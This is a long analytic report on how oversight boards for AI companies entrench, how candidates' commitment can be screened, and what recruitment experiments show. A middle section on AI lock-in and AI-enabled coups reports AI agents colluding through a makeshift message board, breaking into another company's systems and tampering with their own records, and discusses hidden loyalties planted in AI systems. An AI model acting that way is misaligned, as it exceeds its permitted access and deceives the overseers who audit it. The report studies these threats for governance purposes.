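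In the paper's model, the most competent government always emerges when incumbents have no veto. If a change needs the consent of even one incumbent, a worse government can last forever, and in some cases the worst possible one does. Adding more vetoes does not always make the outcome worse. But when circumstances change, governments with fewer vetoes are more likely to end up with competent people. Egorov told Boerner, in *Which Form of Government Is Best?*, that flexibility "is really where democracies excel".

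This result depends on incumbents valuing their seats as ends in themselves. An overseer committed to the body's purpose would give up a seat to a better successor, so value screening could ease the problem. It would not remove the kind of deadlock Roberts described, because a committed member may still block an improvement for fear that the next majority would undermine that purpose.

### Factions and the quality of recruits

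Most oversight bodies have a fixed number of seats. Cai and Feng modelled such a body in *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*. Each period, the members admit one newcomer, and then one existing member leaves at random. Every candidate has a level of ability, which benefits everyone, and belongs to one of two factions. The majority faction shares out prizes, such as funds or prestigious posts, among its members.

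When the prizes are small, a three-member club that votes by majority favours its own faction but still admits very able opponents, and control changes hands over time. When the prizes are large, a two-member majority rejects every candidate from the other faction, however able, and keeps control permanently. Cai and Feng call this a glass ceiling. The club loses talent as a result, which would seriously harm an AI oversight body that needs scarce technical experts.

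Requiring unanimous approval of new members helps only when the stakes are low. In that case it raises standards, because both factions must accept each newcomer. When the stakes are high, a lone opponent can veto every candidate the majority likes, or both sides can block each other for a long time. Unanimity is therefore a risky safeguard for a board that is already badly split.

*Organizational Spirals and Spontaneous Affirmative Action* (Moisson and Tirole, 2020) models a body whose members want able recruits but also prefer people like themselves. In the model, small differences in the starting membership can set off a virtuous or a vicious spiral.

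### A body of five seats

In Cai and Feng's model, members can see which faction a candidate belongs to. Values are harder to see, so a committed majority will sometimes admit a candidate who only appears to share its values. The calculation below is original to this report and illustrates how much these mistakes matter.

A body has five seats, and committed members hold four. Each year one randomly chosen member leaves. The side that had the majority before the departure picks the successor, choosing someone of its own kind with probability a.

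Suppose that there are k committed members, where k is 3, 4 or 5. Their number falls by one if a committed member leaves and the majority picks wrongly, which has a chance of (k/5)(1 − a). It rises by one if an uncommitted member leaves and the majority picks correctly, which has a chance of ((5 − k)/5)a. Let T(k) be the average number of years it takes for the number to fall from k to k − 1. Then

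T(k) = [1 + (chance of a rise) × T(k + 1)] / (chance of a fall).

A body with five committed members cannot gain another, so the calculation starts there. With a = 0.9:

- T(5) = 1 / 0.1 = 10
- T(4) = (1 + 0.18 × 10) / 0.08 = 35
- T(3) = (1 + 0.36 × 35) / 0.06 ≈ 227

Committed members lose their majority when their number falls from four to two, which takes 35 + 227 = 262 years on average. With a = 0.7, the three figures are 3.3, 6.1 and 15.1, and the majority lasts about 21 years. If each successor is as likely to be uncommitted as committed, it lasts about 8 years. The time varies widely around these averages, and the chance of losing the majority within ten years is about 5 per cent with a = 0.9 and 37 per cent with a = 0.7.

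The same calculation applies once the uncommitted side has a majority. If that side recognises its own kind equally well, a majority of three with a = 0.9 will control the body for about 227 years. Accurate selection therefore prolongs the founders' initial control, but it also prolongs the other side's control after a change of majority. Over a long enough period, each side is in control half the time, however accurate the selection.

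How hard it is for committed members to regain a majority depends heavily on whether the uncommitted members act as a faction. If they simply pick successors without regard to values, the committed side regains its majority in about 5 years when half the candidates are committed, and in about 38 years when only a fifth are. A faction loyal to a company's founder would be much harder to remove. It might even choose like-minded successors more accurately than committed members do, because the founder can vouch for personal allies.

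The calculation also assumes that accuracy never changes. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 whenever committed members hold only three seats, perhaps because good candidates avoid a divided board, the committed majority lasts about 95 years rather than 262.

### Adding one check at a time

The next table changes one feature of the body at a time. The committed side starts with four seats, and a is 0.9 except in the second row.

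| Arrangement | Committed majority lasts | Uncommitted majority then lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Members choose every successor | 262 years | 227 years |
| The same, with a = 0.7 | 21 years | 15 years |
| Members stay twice as long, so one leaves every two years | 523 years | 453 years |
| All five terms end together every five years | 584 years | 584 years |
| An outsider fills two vacancies in five, choosing a committed person half the time | 28 years | 21 years |
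| The same, but the outsider chooses a committed person 70 per cent of the time | 63 years | 12 years |

An outside appointer has the largest effect. One who chooses at random makes any majority, good or bad, much easier to dislodge. If the outsider chooses committed people 70 per cent of the time, they control the body about 81 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with half in a closed body. If the outsider is the company under review and prefers compliant people, the same arithmetic favours them, which works against the body's purpose.

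Members might also respond to the check. *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) examines the unintended consequences of several ways to intervene in bodies that choose their own members, including giving someone the power to overrule the majority. In the five-seat body, a majority that expects an unfriendly outsider to fill the next vacancy might care more about a candidate's loyalty and less about their ability.

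Term limits mainly affect how fast the body changes. A limit that cuts average service from ten years to five halves the time a majority lasts, whether it is good or bad. That is worth having if the founders doubt their first choices, but a drawback if they are confident in them.

Staggered terms do little to protect a body from its own mistakes. If members serve exactly five years and one term ends each year, the committed majority lasts about 240 years. It lasts 584 years if all the terms end together, because a majority of three can then refill all five seats, undoing earlier mistakes. Staggering is more useful when an outsider fills every seat. If that outsider turned hostile, four committed members who left one at a time at random would keep their majority for about three years on average, whereas they could lose it in a day if all their terms ended together. Three years may be long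 enough for a court or a legislature to act.

### Three routes of decay

The five-seat body loses its founding values as members are replaced. Each newcomer is slightly more or less likely to hold those values, and mistakes add up. They are hard to correct when appointments form a closed loop. In Iran, for example, the Guardian Council vets candidates for the assembly that chooses the leader, and the leader appoints half the council. Letting an outsider fill some seats breaks the loop, but it also gives the outsider's preferences some influence.

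Members can also change their minds in office, as some judges have moved ideologically during long careers. If 5 per cent of committed members lose their commitment each year, about 77 per cent of those who were committed when appointed remain so after five years, and 60 per cent after ten. Term limits help more with this problem than with bad replacements, because they remove members before many have changed. However, some changes of mind are improvements. An overseer who becomes less worried about a danger may have been captured, or may have seen good evidence that the danger was smaller than expected.

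The hardest change to notice is in how members understand the founding purpose. The same people can stay and sincerely repeat the same words while coming to mean something else by them. A board charged with making sure that AI benefits humanity might start by accepting delay for the sake of safety and end by treating delay as a harm to everyone who would have used the product. Screening new members can't correct this, because sitting members will look for commitment to the purpose as they now understand it. Publishing the reasons for decisions helps, since outsiders can compare a decision with one made ten years earlier. Founders can also write specific duties into a charter, but these may not suit later technology.

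### Whether AI could make entrenchment permanent

Death, changes of mind and the need for other people's cooperation have always limited entrenched groups. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman dated to October 2022, argues that advanced AI could remove these limits. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that institutions built on such systems could pursue a wide variety of fixed aims for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

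Its proposals cover all three routes of decay. AI systems would not age, and copies kept in many places would survive accidents, so an institution could avoid replacing its members. To deal with changes in its members' minds, it could start a copy of an AI in its original state whenever a hard case arose. It could also ask many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. To preserve the meaning of its purpose, it could store minds as well as texts. It could then ask a stored mind about a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

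As on a board, a majority vote among AI systems gives no protection against shared errors, and copies of one model share their training. Finnveden and colleagues rely on voting only to counter random drift. For systematic errors, they suggest redesigning the system, keeping it away from the inputs that cause the errors or, in an extreme case, stopping all reasoning that might change the institution's values. A company that took this last step would have overseers who could not learn.

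The paper expresses confidence that information could survive and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less confidence that anyone can give AI systems the intended values and preserve them. It argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and the longest periods it considers assume an institution with unchallenged economic and military power. Holden Karnofsky had used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but he conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

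It is also unclear how much death limits rulers now. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall because other people remove them, and the need for human cooperation limits them most.

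Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that limit in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, but AI systems could do their work instead. The paper warns of AI workforces openly loyal to a leader, of loyalties that developers hide inside AI systems, and of a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models. The heads of an AI company could be such a group, and their overseers would be among the few people able to notice.

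A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, applied these risk factors to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It highlighted a scenario from the earlier work in which someone hacks autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis. Disabling some systems and seizing others could be enough, so the hacker might not need to control a whole army. The scenario requires a military that already relies widely on fully autonomous systems.

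In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument about checks on power in general. They wrote that such checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else, and that rapidly self-improving AI could give one actor that advantage. They also gave reasons why it might not: rivals may obtain the same technology, AI may help defenders more than attackers, and physical experiments and supply chains could slow progress.

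Their paper also contains evidence that loyal AI workforces are not yet easy to build. About 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, which were meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. A leader who replaced human staff with agents like these could not count on them to obey. That makes a lasting seizure of power harder to organise, but it does not help overseers, who would have to watch both the leader and the agents.

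*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues in reply that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it must also explain why the available means of correction fail. In the five-seat body, they fail when the people who would correct others owe their seats to them. Courts, voters and rival companies do not owe their positions to an AI company's board, so a permanent takeover would also require a way around them.

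One possible way is for those outsiders to lose their bargaining power. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that a government whose income comes from AI rather than from people's work would have less reason to respond to its citizens, and compares such a government to states that live on oil. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political say, which suggests that people could lose influence without becoming poor.

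Accountability can also weaken without a coup or especially capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different political regimes and found that those that enabled authoritarian practices shared features such as overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, regardless of regime type. These systems were not necessarily accurate or advanced.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a case in which officials still sign every decision, but the AI infrastructure they depend on determines their options. A board in this position could keep its members, values and legal powers and still lose control. The paper argues that dividing power among several bodies helps only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery. A committee with the legal right to halt a model would fail this test if the managers who wanted to release the model also ran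 the only systems that could shut it down.

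## How well character and loyalty can be tested

In the five-seat model, a committed majority lasts for centuries on average if members are good at picking successors, but for less than a decade if each choice is a coin toss. Their skill is limited by how well anyone can tell committed people from those who only look committed. Employers, armies and intelligence agencies have tried to make similar judgments for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence.

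### The arithmetic of a screen

Three numbers determine how far to trust a value screen. Its sensitivity is the share of committed candidates who pass, and its specificity is the share of uncommitted candidates who fail. The base rate is the share of all candidates who are committed.

Suppose that 100 people want a seat, 20 of them are committed, and a test classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It would pass 16 of the 20 committed candidates and 16 of the other 80, so a board that relied on it would have only an even chance of filling each seat with a committed candidate.

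For nine in ten of those picked from the same pool to be committed, the test would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time. Finding better candidates is easier than making the test that accurate. If half the pool were committed, the original test would produce a group that was 80 per cent committed. Adding a second test of the same quality would achieve the same result with the original pool if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, but together they would reject about 7 of the 20 committed candidates. The mistakes probably would be related, since someone who can charm an interviewer can often charm a referee too.

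This example also assumes that uncommitted candidates don't try to beat the test, but they have a reason to if the post is valuable enough. Suppose that faking commitment convincingly takes effort worth $50,000 to a candidate and raises the chance of appointment by 10 percentage points. Faking it is then worthwhile only if the post is worth more than $500,000 to that person. Few seats on a charity's board are worth that much, but a seat with the power to delay a product worth billions could be, especially to someone with a wealthy backer.

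If half of the 80 uncommitted candidates learn to pass as often as committed ones do, the committed share of those who pass drops from 50 to 29 per cent. If all 80 learn, it drops to 20 per cent, the same as in the original pool, and the test is useless. Researchers who had checked the test on people with little to gain would not have seen this. A valuable post may also attract more people who want it for its own sake, which recruitment experiments can measure directly.

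### Integrity tests

Many employers give applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct. Some tests include direct questions about past dishonesty, while others measure traits such as conscientiousness. Researchers judge these tests by the correlation between people's scores and their later behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

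Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, combined 665 correlations based on 576,460 data points. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between scores on integrity tests and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and estimated correlations of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct.

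If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means about 63 per cent of people in the top half on the test will be in the top half on the job. With a correlation of 0.15, the figure is 55 per cent, and chance alone would give 50. To reach 80 per cent, a test would need a correlation of about 0.81.

The two estimates differ largely because the researchers disagreed about which studies to count. *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. The reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), reported that only about 30 per cent of the older studies that could be obtained met the new analysis's criteria.

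Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that integrity tests correlated more strongly with job performance in studies by test publishers (0.27 on average) than in studies by others (0.12). Publishers profit from good results, though they may also have better data. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* that even the newer analysis confirmed a meaningful link between test scores and misconduct.

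A more serious concern for testing overseers is how the studies measured misconduct. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Self-reports may overstate the correlation, because people who describe themselves too favorably on the test may do the same when a researcher asks what they have done. Records understate it, because employers catch only some misconduct. The true figure probably lies in between.

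An earlier technical report, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, warned that studies measuring scores and behaviour at the same time may overstate how well a test works in real hiring. It also found that the tests predicted general disruptive behaviour better than theft alone. A vote against a chief executive is a single, rare act, and it is less like the behaviour in these studies than theft is.

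### The polygraph

Governments have more at stake than most employers, and some have used the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using it to screen employees at American nuclear weapons laboratories. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, take a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

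| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the second, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do 8 of the 10 spies. Doctors have a similar problem when they screen for rare diseases, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

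Even these figures were generous, because all 57 studies behind the council's accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where both sides know what would count as a lie. Screening questions are vaguer, so an employee may not know whether an old conversation counts as revealing a secret. The council also worried that people could learn to manipulate their responses, and that serious spies had the strongest reasons to learn.

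In 2006 the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, stopped giving employees screening polygraphs unless there was a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The council had acknowledged that polygraphs might still deter spies and prompt confessions, but only because people believe they work.

The odds are better when searching for committed overseers, who are surely more common than one in a thousand, but the quality being tested is vaguer. A candidate for an AI company's board may sincerely promise to put safety before revenue and still not know what they would do if the two conflicted.

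### Guarding nuclear weapons

The American armed forces have never relied on screening alone to control nuclear weapons. Under their Personnel Reliability Program, people who work with the weapons must first pass a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their files and an interview. Their superiors then monitor them and can remove them from nuclear duties by withdrawing their certification.

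*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the programme's yearly decertification figures. In 1975 the programme decertified 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3 per cent. The rate peaked at 5.0 per cent in 1978 and fell to 2.9 per cent by 1990, when 1,900 of 66,510 people lost their certification. Drug abuse was the most common cause over the period, and Abrams attributed the decline mainly to drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy introduced in 1981.

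All of these people had passed the initial screen. The totals don't separate those it had misjudged from those who changed later, but either way the military needed to keep watching. Monitoring also missed people. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or others. One of them was Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the missile submarine Michigan. The navy later learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

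ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists a certifying official's loss of confidence in someone's reliability among the grounds for disqualification. Officials can also suspend a person for up to a year while they investigate a concern. Removing people on little more than suspicion makes sense for a missile crew, because one officer can replace another and a mistake could be catastrophic. It would be a poor rule for an AI company's trustees, because managers would soon lose confidence in any trustee who opposed them.

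Inspection can also distract from the work it is meant to protect. Reviews of the US nuclear forces in 2014 found that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on the inspections than on people's reliability, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may perform a critical task alone, on the assumption that screening will miss some unreliable people. Land-based missiles had a stricter version when Abrams wrote. Even after an authorisation code arrived, four officers in two control capsules each had to decide to launch, and any other capsule could send a command to stop them. If 3 per cent of officers were unreliable, both members of a random pair would be unreliable about one time in 1,100, and all four members of a random group about one time in 1.2 million. Submarines were less secure,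 because a captain and several officers could physically launch a missile without outside permission.

An AI company could copy the nuclear rule by requiring two overseers to approve each release. But the nuclear rule is designed to stop people from doing something terrible, and an overseer is more likely to fail by doing nothing, so it matters which action needs two people. Suppose half of the overseers are committed, as they would be after the 80 per cent test. If both must approve a release, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is committed and can block it. If both must agree to halt a release, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both are committed.

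### Insiders who passed the checks

These calculations also assume that people act independently. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. No test of the managers' honesty would have prevented the theft. The guide also cites a database of insider crimes in which about 10 per cent were conspiracies.

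In "A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats", Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan argue that organisations are prone to overlook threats from insiders when they think of their staff as a carefully screened elite. In 1984 two Sikh bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, a few months after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists. One of the bodyguards was her personal favourite. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she felt she could not then claim to be secular. Moving them might have saved her life, but it would also have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect.

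Colleagues often see warning signs and keep quiet. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent had already worried supervisors or co-workers. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombers to his colleagues for years, yet every formal evaluation of him was positive. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and he was about to move to another base anyway. References for a board candidate can have the same weakness, because a former employer has little to gain from being frank.

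Bunn and Sagan's most troubling case for anyone who selects people for their commitment is the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. They write that the best available evidence suggests Bruce Ivins, a senior army scientist, sent the letters mainly to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. He would easily have passed a test of concern about biological attacks. They conclude that screening for loyalty will not stop people who do harm "in pursuit of a distorted vision of the public good".

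Some of their cases also count against procedural checks. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database to see whether he was under investigation, and avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph. At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, a security contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks, but its managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. An AI company that knows which tests an evaluator will run could prepare in the same way.

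### The Oppenheimer hearing

A loyalty test can also remove someone whose advice is unwelcome. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The government went ahead with the programme, and Oppenheimer made enemies among the bomb's supporters.

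In 1954 a three-member board held a hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. The board found him loyal but recommended against him by two votes to one, and the Atomic Energy Commission then revoked his clearance by four votes to one. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance* explains that the ruling rested on supposed flaws of character, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and not on any security violations.

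The case against Oppenheimer had some basis. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about how a friend had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. But the government had known about this for years and had still cleared him in 1947. By 1954 his advice had made him powerful opponents, and the old evidence looked worse to them. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision.

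Trustees of an AI company could face a similar hearing if managers mistook opposition to a release for disloyalty to the mission. It would be safer for an outside body to hear any case for removing them.

### Screening out malevolent people

A company or government could try to exclude the most dangerous people instead of looking for good values. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed developing tests for manipulativeness (which psychologists call Machiavellianism), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed such traits, and that similar people who controlled advanced AI could do even more lasting harm. They wanted tests that candidates could not manipulate, for use on heads of government, chief executives and people whose feedback shapes powerful AI systems.

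One clear advantage of screening for malevolence is that people who disagree about how quickly to release AI models can still agree that a sadist shouldn't oversee them. The test's errors also matter less than the polygraph's if there are plenty of candidates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group. It wrongly rejects 99 decent people, but only one of the 892 who pass is malevolent. A company choosing five trustees can do without those 99 people more easily than a laboratory can do without the 1,598 loyal employees who fail a polygraph.

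However, some of the 10 malevolent candidates will be harder to catch than others. Althaus and Baumann point out that studies of psychopaths draw heavily on prisoners, while the most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of prison and hide their character. If the test catches only 3 of the 10, about one in 128 of those who pass will be malevolent, only slightly better than the one in 100 before the test.

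A clever liar can beat questionnaires and interviews, so Althaus and Baumann considered several alternatives. Former colleagues can describe how someone behaved, but that person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to develop them on people with a diagnosis, who are probably unlike those who avoid one. They also suggested extensive background checks of the kind intelligence agencies use.

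Their essay acknowledges other objections. A government could brand its opponents as psychopaths, much as the Atomic Energy Commission found flaws in Oppenheimer's character. Testing for inborn traits may be unfair to people who have done nothing wrong. Extremist ideologies have plausibly done more harm than the personalities of individual leaders, and many of the world's worst problems come from incompetence or indifference. The essay also concedes that democracy and the separation of powers, which are procedural checks, may already be among the best defences against malevolent rulers.

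Later work has not settled whether such tests are feasible. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, recommends working on the problem only "sometimes" because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities. Follow-up essays listed on the EA Forum's page of the same name were still discussing what malevolence is and whether there is reason to be optimistic about measuring it.

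For now, excluding candidates with a documented record of cruelty or fraud seems more defensible than testing for hidden traits. It would catch fewer people, but candidates could see the evidence and respond to it.

### Evidence from past sacrifices

The best evidence that a candidate is committed to a cause may be what they have already given up for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back. Willingness to take such a loss is harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire, because few people would risk that much money for a cause they didn't care about.

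Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates are committed, and that 10 per cent of the committed candidates have made a large sacrifice, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others. Of the 24 candidates who have made one, 20 are committed. That is 83 per cent, much better than the 50 per cent from the earlier test. These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real drawback. A board choosing only from this group would overlook 180 committed people, most of whom may never have had to choose between their principles and a fortune. The lack of a sacrifice is very weak evidence against someone, because 18 per cent of the remaining candidates are committed, compared with 20 per cent of the whole pool.

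Sacrifices become less informative once people expect a reward for them. Giving up $200,000 by resigning from a job could be a good investment if it led to a seat worth millions. Boards should give more weight to sacrifices that people made before such seats existed, and should consider what the person could afford, since a million dollars means less to a billionaire.

A sacrifice also doesn't show what the person was committed to. Someone who resigns in protest may care about safety, or may have quarrelled with a manager and had another offer waiting. The National Research Council's warning about inferring future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different also applies here. Leaving a company takes courage, but a trustee may need the patience to stay for years and argue with colleagues. People who did that inside a company often have no public record of it, so anyone running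 a search like the one for Anthropic's first trustees would have to ask the candidates' colleagues.

A company can also require overseers to give up their equity when they take the post. This tests commitment a little, because people who mainly want money may look elsewhere. But it is mainly useful as a procedural check, because it also restrains overseers who were chosen by mistake.

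## Field experiments on recruitment and on audits

A rule that overseers must give up their equity affects who applies as well as how they behave in the role. Pay, promotion prospects and the wording of an advertisement can do the same, and interviewers cannot select committed people who never apply. Economists have measured these effects by advertising the same public job differently in randomly chosen places. Others have tested audits by choosing at random which officials or factories face them.

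### Advertising the same job in different ways

A Mexican government programme advertised public jobs at 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others, choosing the sites at random. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the results of exams that tested applicants' ability, personality and motivation. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty.)

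The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no evidence that it attracted people less inclined towards public service. People were also more likely to accept a job at the higher salary. But applicants took the test of public-service motivation while hoping for a job, and those at the better-paid sites had more reason to exaggerate it. The experiment also did not measure how well the people hired then did their jobs.

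Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found that advertising higher pay did put off motivated people in rural Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. They would visit households to give advice and carry out checks before and after births, and earn a margin on sales of goods such as soap and medicines. Because existing promoters' earnings varied widely, BRAC could truthfully advertise three different monthly earnings. Some leaflets gave the most that a promoter earned, 200,000 shillings (about $59), while others gave the average of 30,000 or the minimum of 7,000.

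J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes an experiment covering 4,863 women. Vacancies advertised with the highest pay figure drew an average of three applicants, compared with two for the lowest. However, women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was high. Two years later, recruits who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the lowest, and they had done fewer checks on mothers.

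Deserranno argues that women inferred from the pay what kind of job it was. She showed the leaflets to a separate group and asked what they expected of the job. Seeing the highest pay figure made women 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put making money ahead of helping the community, from a base of 40.3 per cent. It did not change how hard they expected the work to be or how many hours they thought it would take.

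The Ugandan study also offers some support for screening for values. Deserranno's *Does higher pay attract better applicants?* describes how the women could donate privately to a health charity. Recruits who gave one standard deviation more were 8 percentage points less likely to quit, and those with experience as health volunteers were 11 points less likely. As with other sacrifices, though, the donations were informative partly because the women had little to gain by faking generosity.

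### Why ambition did no harm in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created the post of community health assistant. Officials worried that people who wanted a career in the civil service would care less about their villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* by varying the recruitment posters across 48 districts. The posters promoted the chance to advance to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in half the districts, and service to the community in the other half.

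In all, 1,585 people came for interview, local panels chose two for each health post, and 307 started work. Before they started, all the recruits trained together for a year and learned that they had the same career opportunities, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

Over 18 months, recruits from the districts with service posters made an average of 319 household visits each. Those from the districts with career posters made 94 more (29 per cent) and organised about twice as many community meetings. In the career-poster districts, 30 per cent more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points below the 21 per cent in the service-poster districts.

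The average applicant in the career districts scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for the community (2.34 against 2.51), though the gap could easily be chance. Among those the panels chose, the average was 2.55 in both groups, even though the panels gave more weight to exam results than to concern. Being among the top three candidates in exam results raised someone's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the top three in concern raised it by 3 to 7.

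Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to what able people could earn elsewhere. Suppose the post pays $300 a month. Someone who could earn $500 in another job will apply only if serving the community, together with any hope of promotion, is worth at least $200 a month to them. Someone whose best alternative pays $250 might apply for the money alone. The most able applicants therefore tend to be committed, so a panel that selects for ability also gets committed recruits. If the Zambian panels had picked names at random, the career posters would have given them slightly less committed recruits.

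This explanation holds only if ability is better rewarded outside the job than in it and panels can recognise ability. The Zambian panels had exam results and interviewed nearly five candidates for each position, whereas in Uganda a single BRAC officer typically chose from two or three applicants. The advertisements also differed. A high figure for sales income made the Ugandan job look like shopkeeping, while the Zambian career led to other work in health care, so an applicant could be both ambitious and caring.

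Disappointment may also account for some of the Ugandan result. A woman who expected to earn as much as 200,000 shillings and made 30,000 had a reason to quit, however much she cared about her neighbours. Ashraf and colleagues describe the 14-point gap as the effect of an unwelcome surprise about earnings. The link between donations and staying suggests that commitment mattered too, but it isn't possible to tell from the experiment exactly how much of the gap each explains.

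The Zambian result is encouraging for public bodies that oversee AI. Developers pay skilled researchers far more than most regulators can, so a researcher who could work for a developer but applies to a regulator probably cares about the regulator's purpose. A modest rise in the regulator's pay would not change this. But the argument fails if applicants see the regulator as a route to a better-paid job at a developer, because they then give up little by applying and have a reason to please a future employer. The Zambian case was different, since recruits who hoped to become nurses would still be working for the health ministry.

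Reproducing the effect of the posters with a better test would also be hard. Differences in the traits the researchers measured, such as exam results, explained only 44 per cent of the gap in household visits. The rest came from something the tests missed in the people the career posters attracted.

### Who wants a public job

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked whether dishonest people are more likely to want government jobs. They had university students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest total averages 147 and exceeds 169 only about 2 per cent of the time. Students who reported improbably high totals were more likely to want a government job.

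Hanna and Wang also tried the dice game on government nurses, to see whether it predicted corruption at work. Nurses who seemed to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from their jobs. Choosing the ablest students would not have reduced cheating, because they were no more honest than the rest. In Zambia, by contrast, selecting for ability brought in people who also cared about the work.

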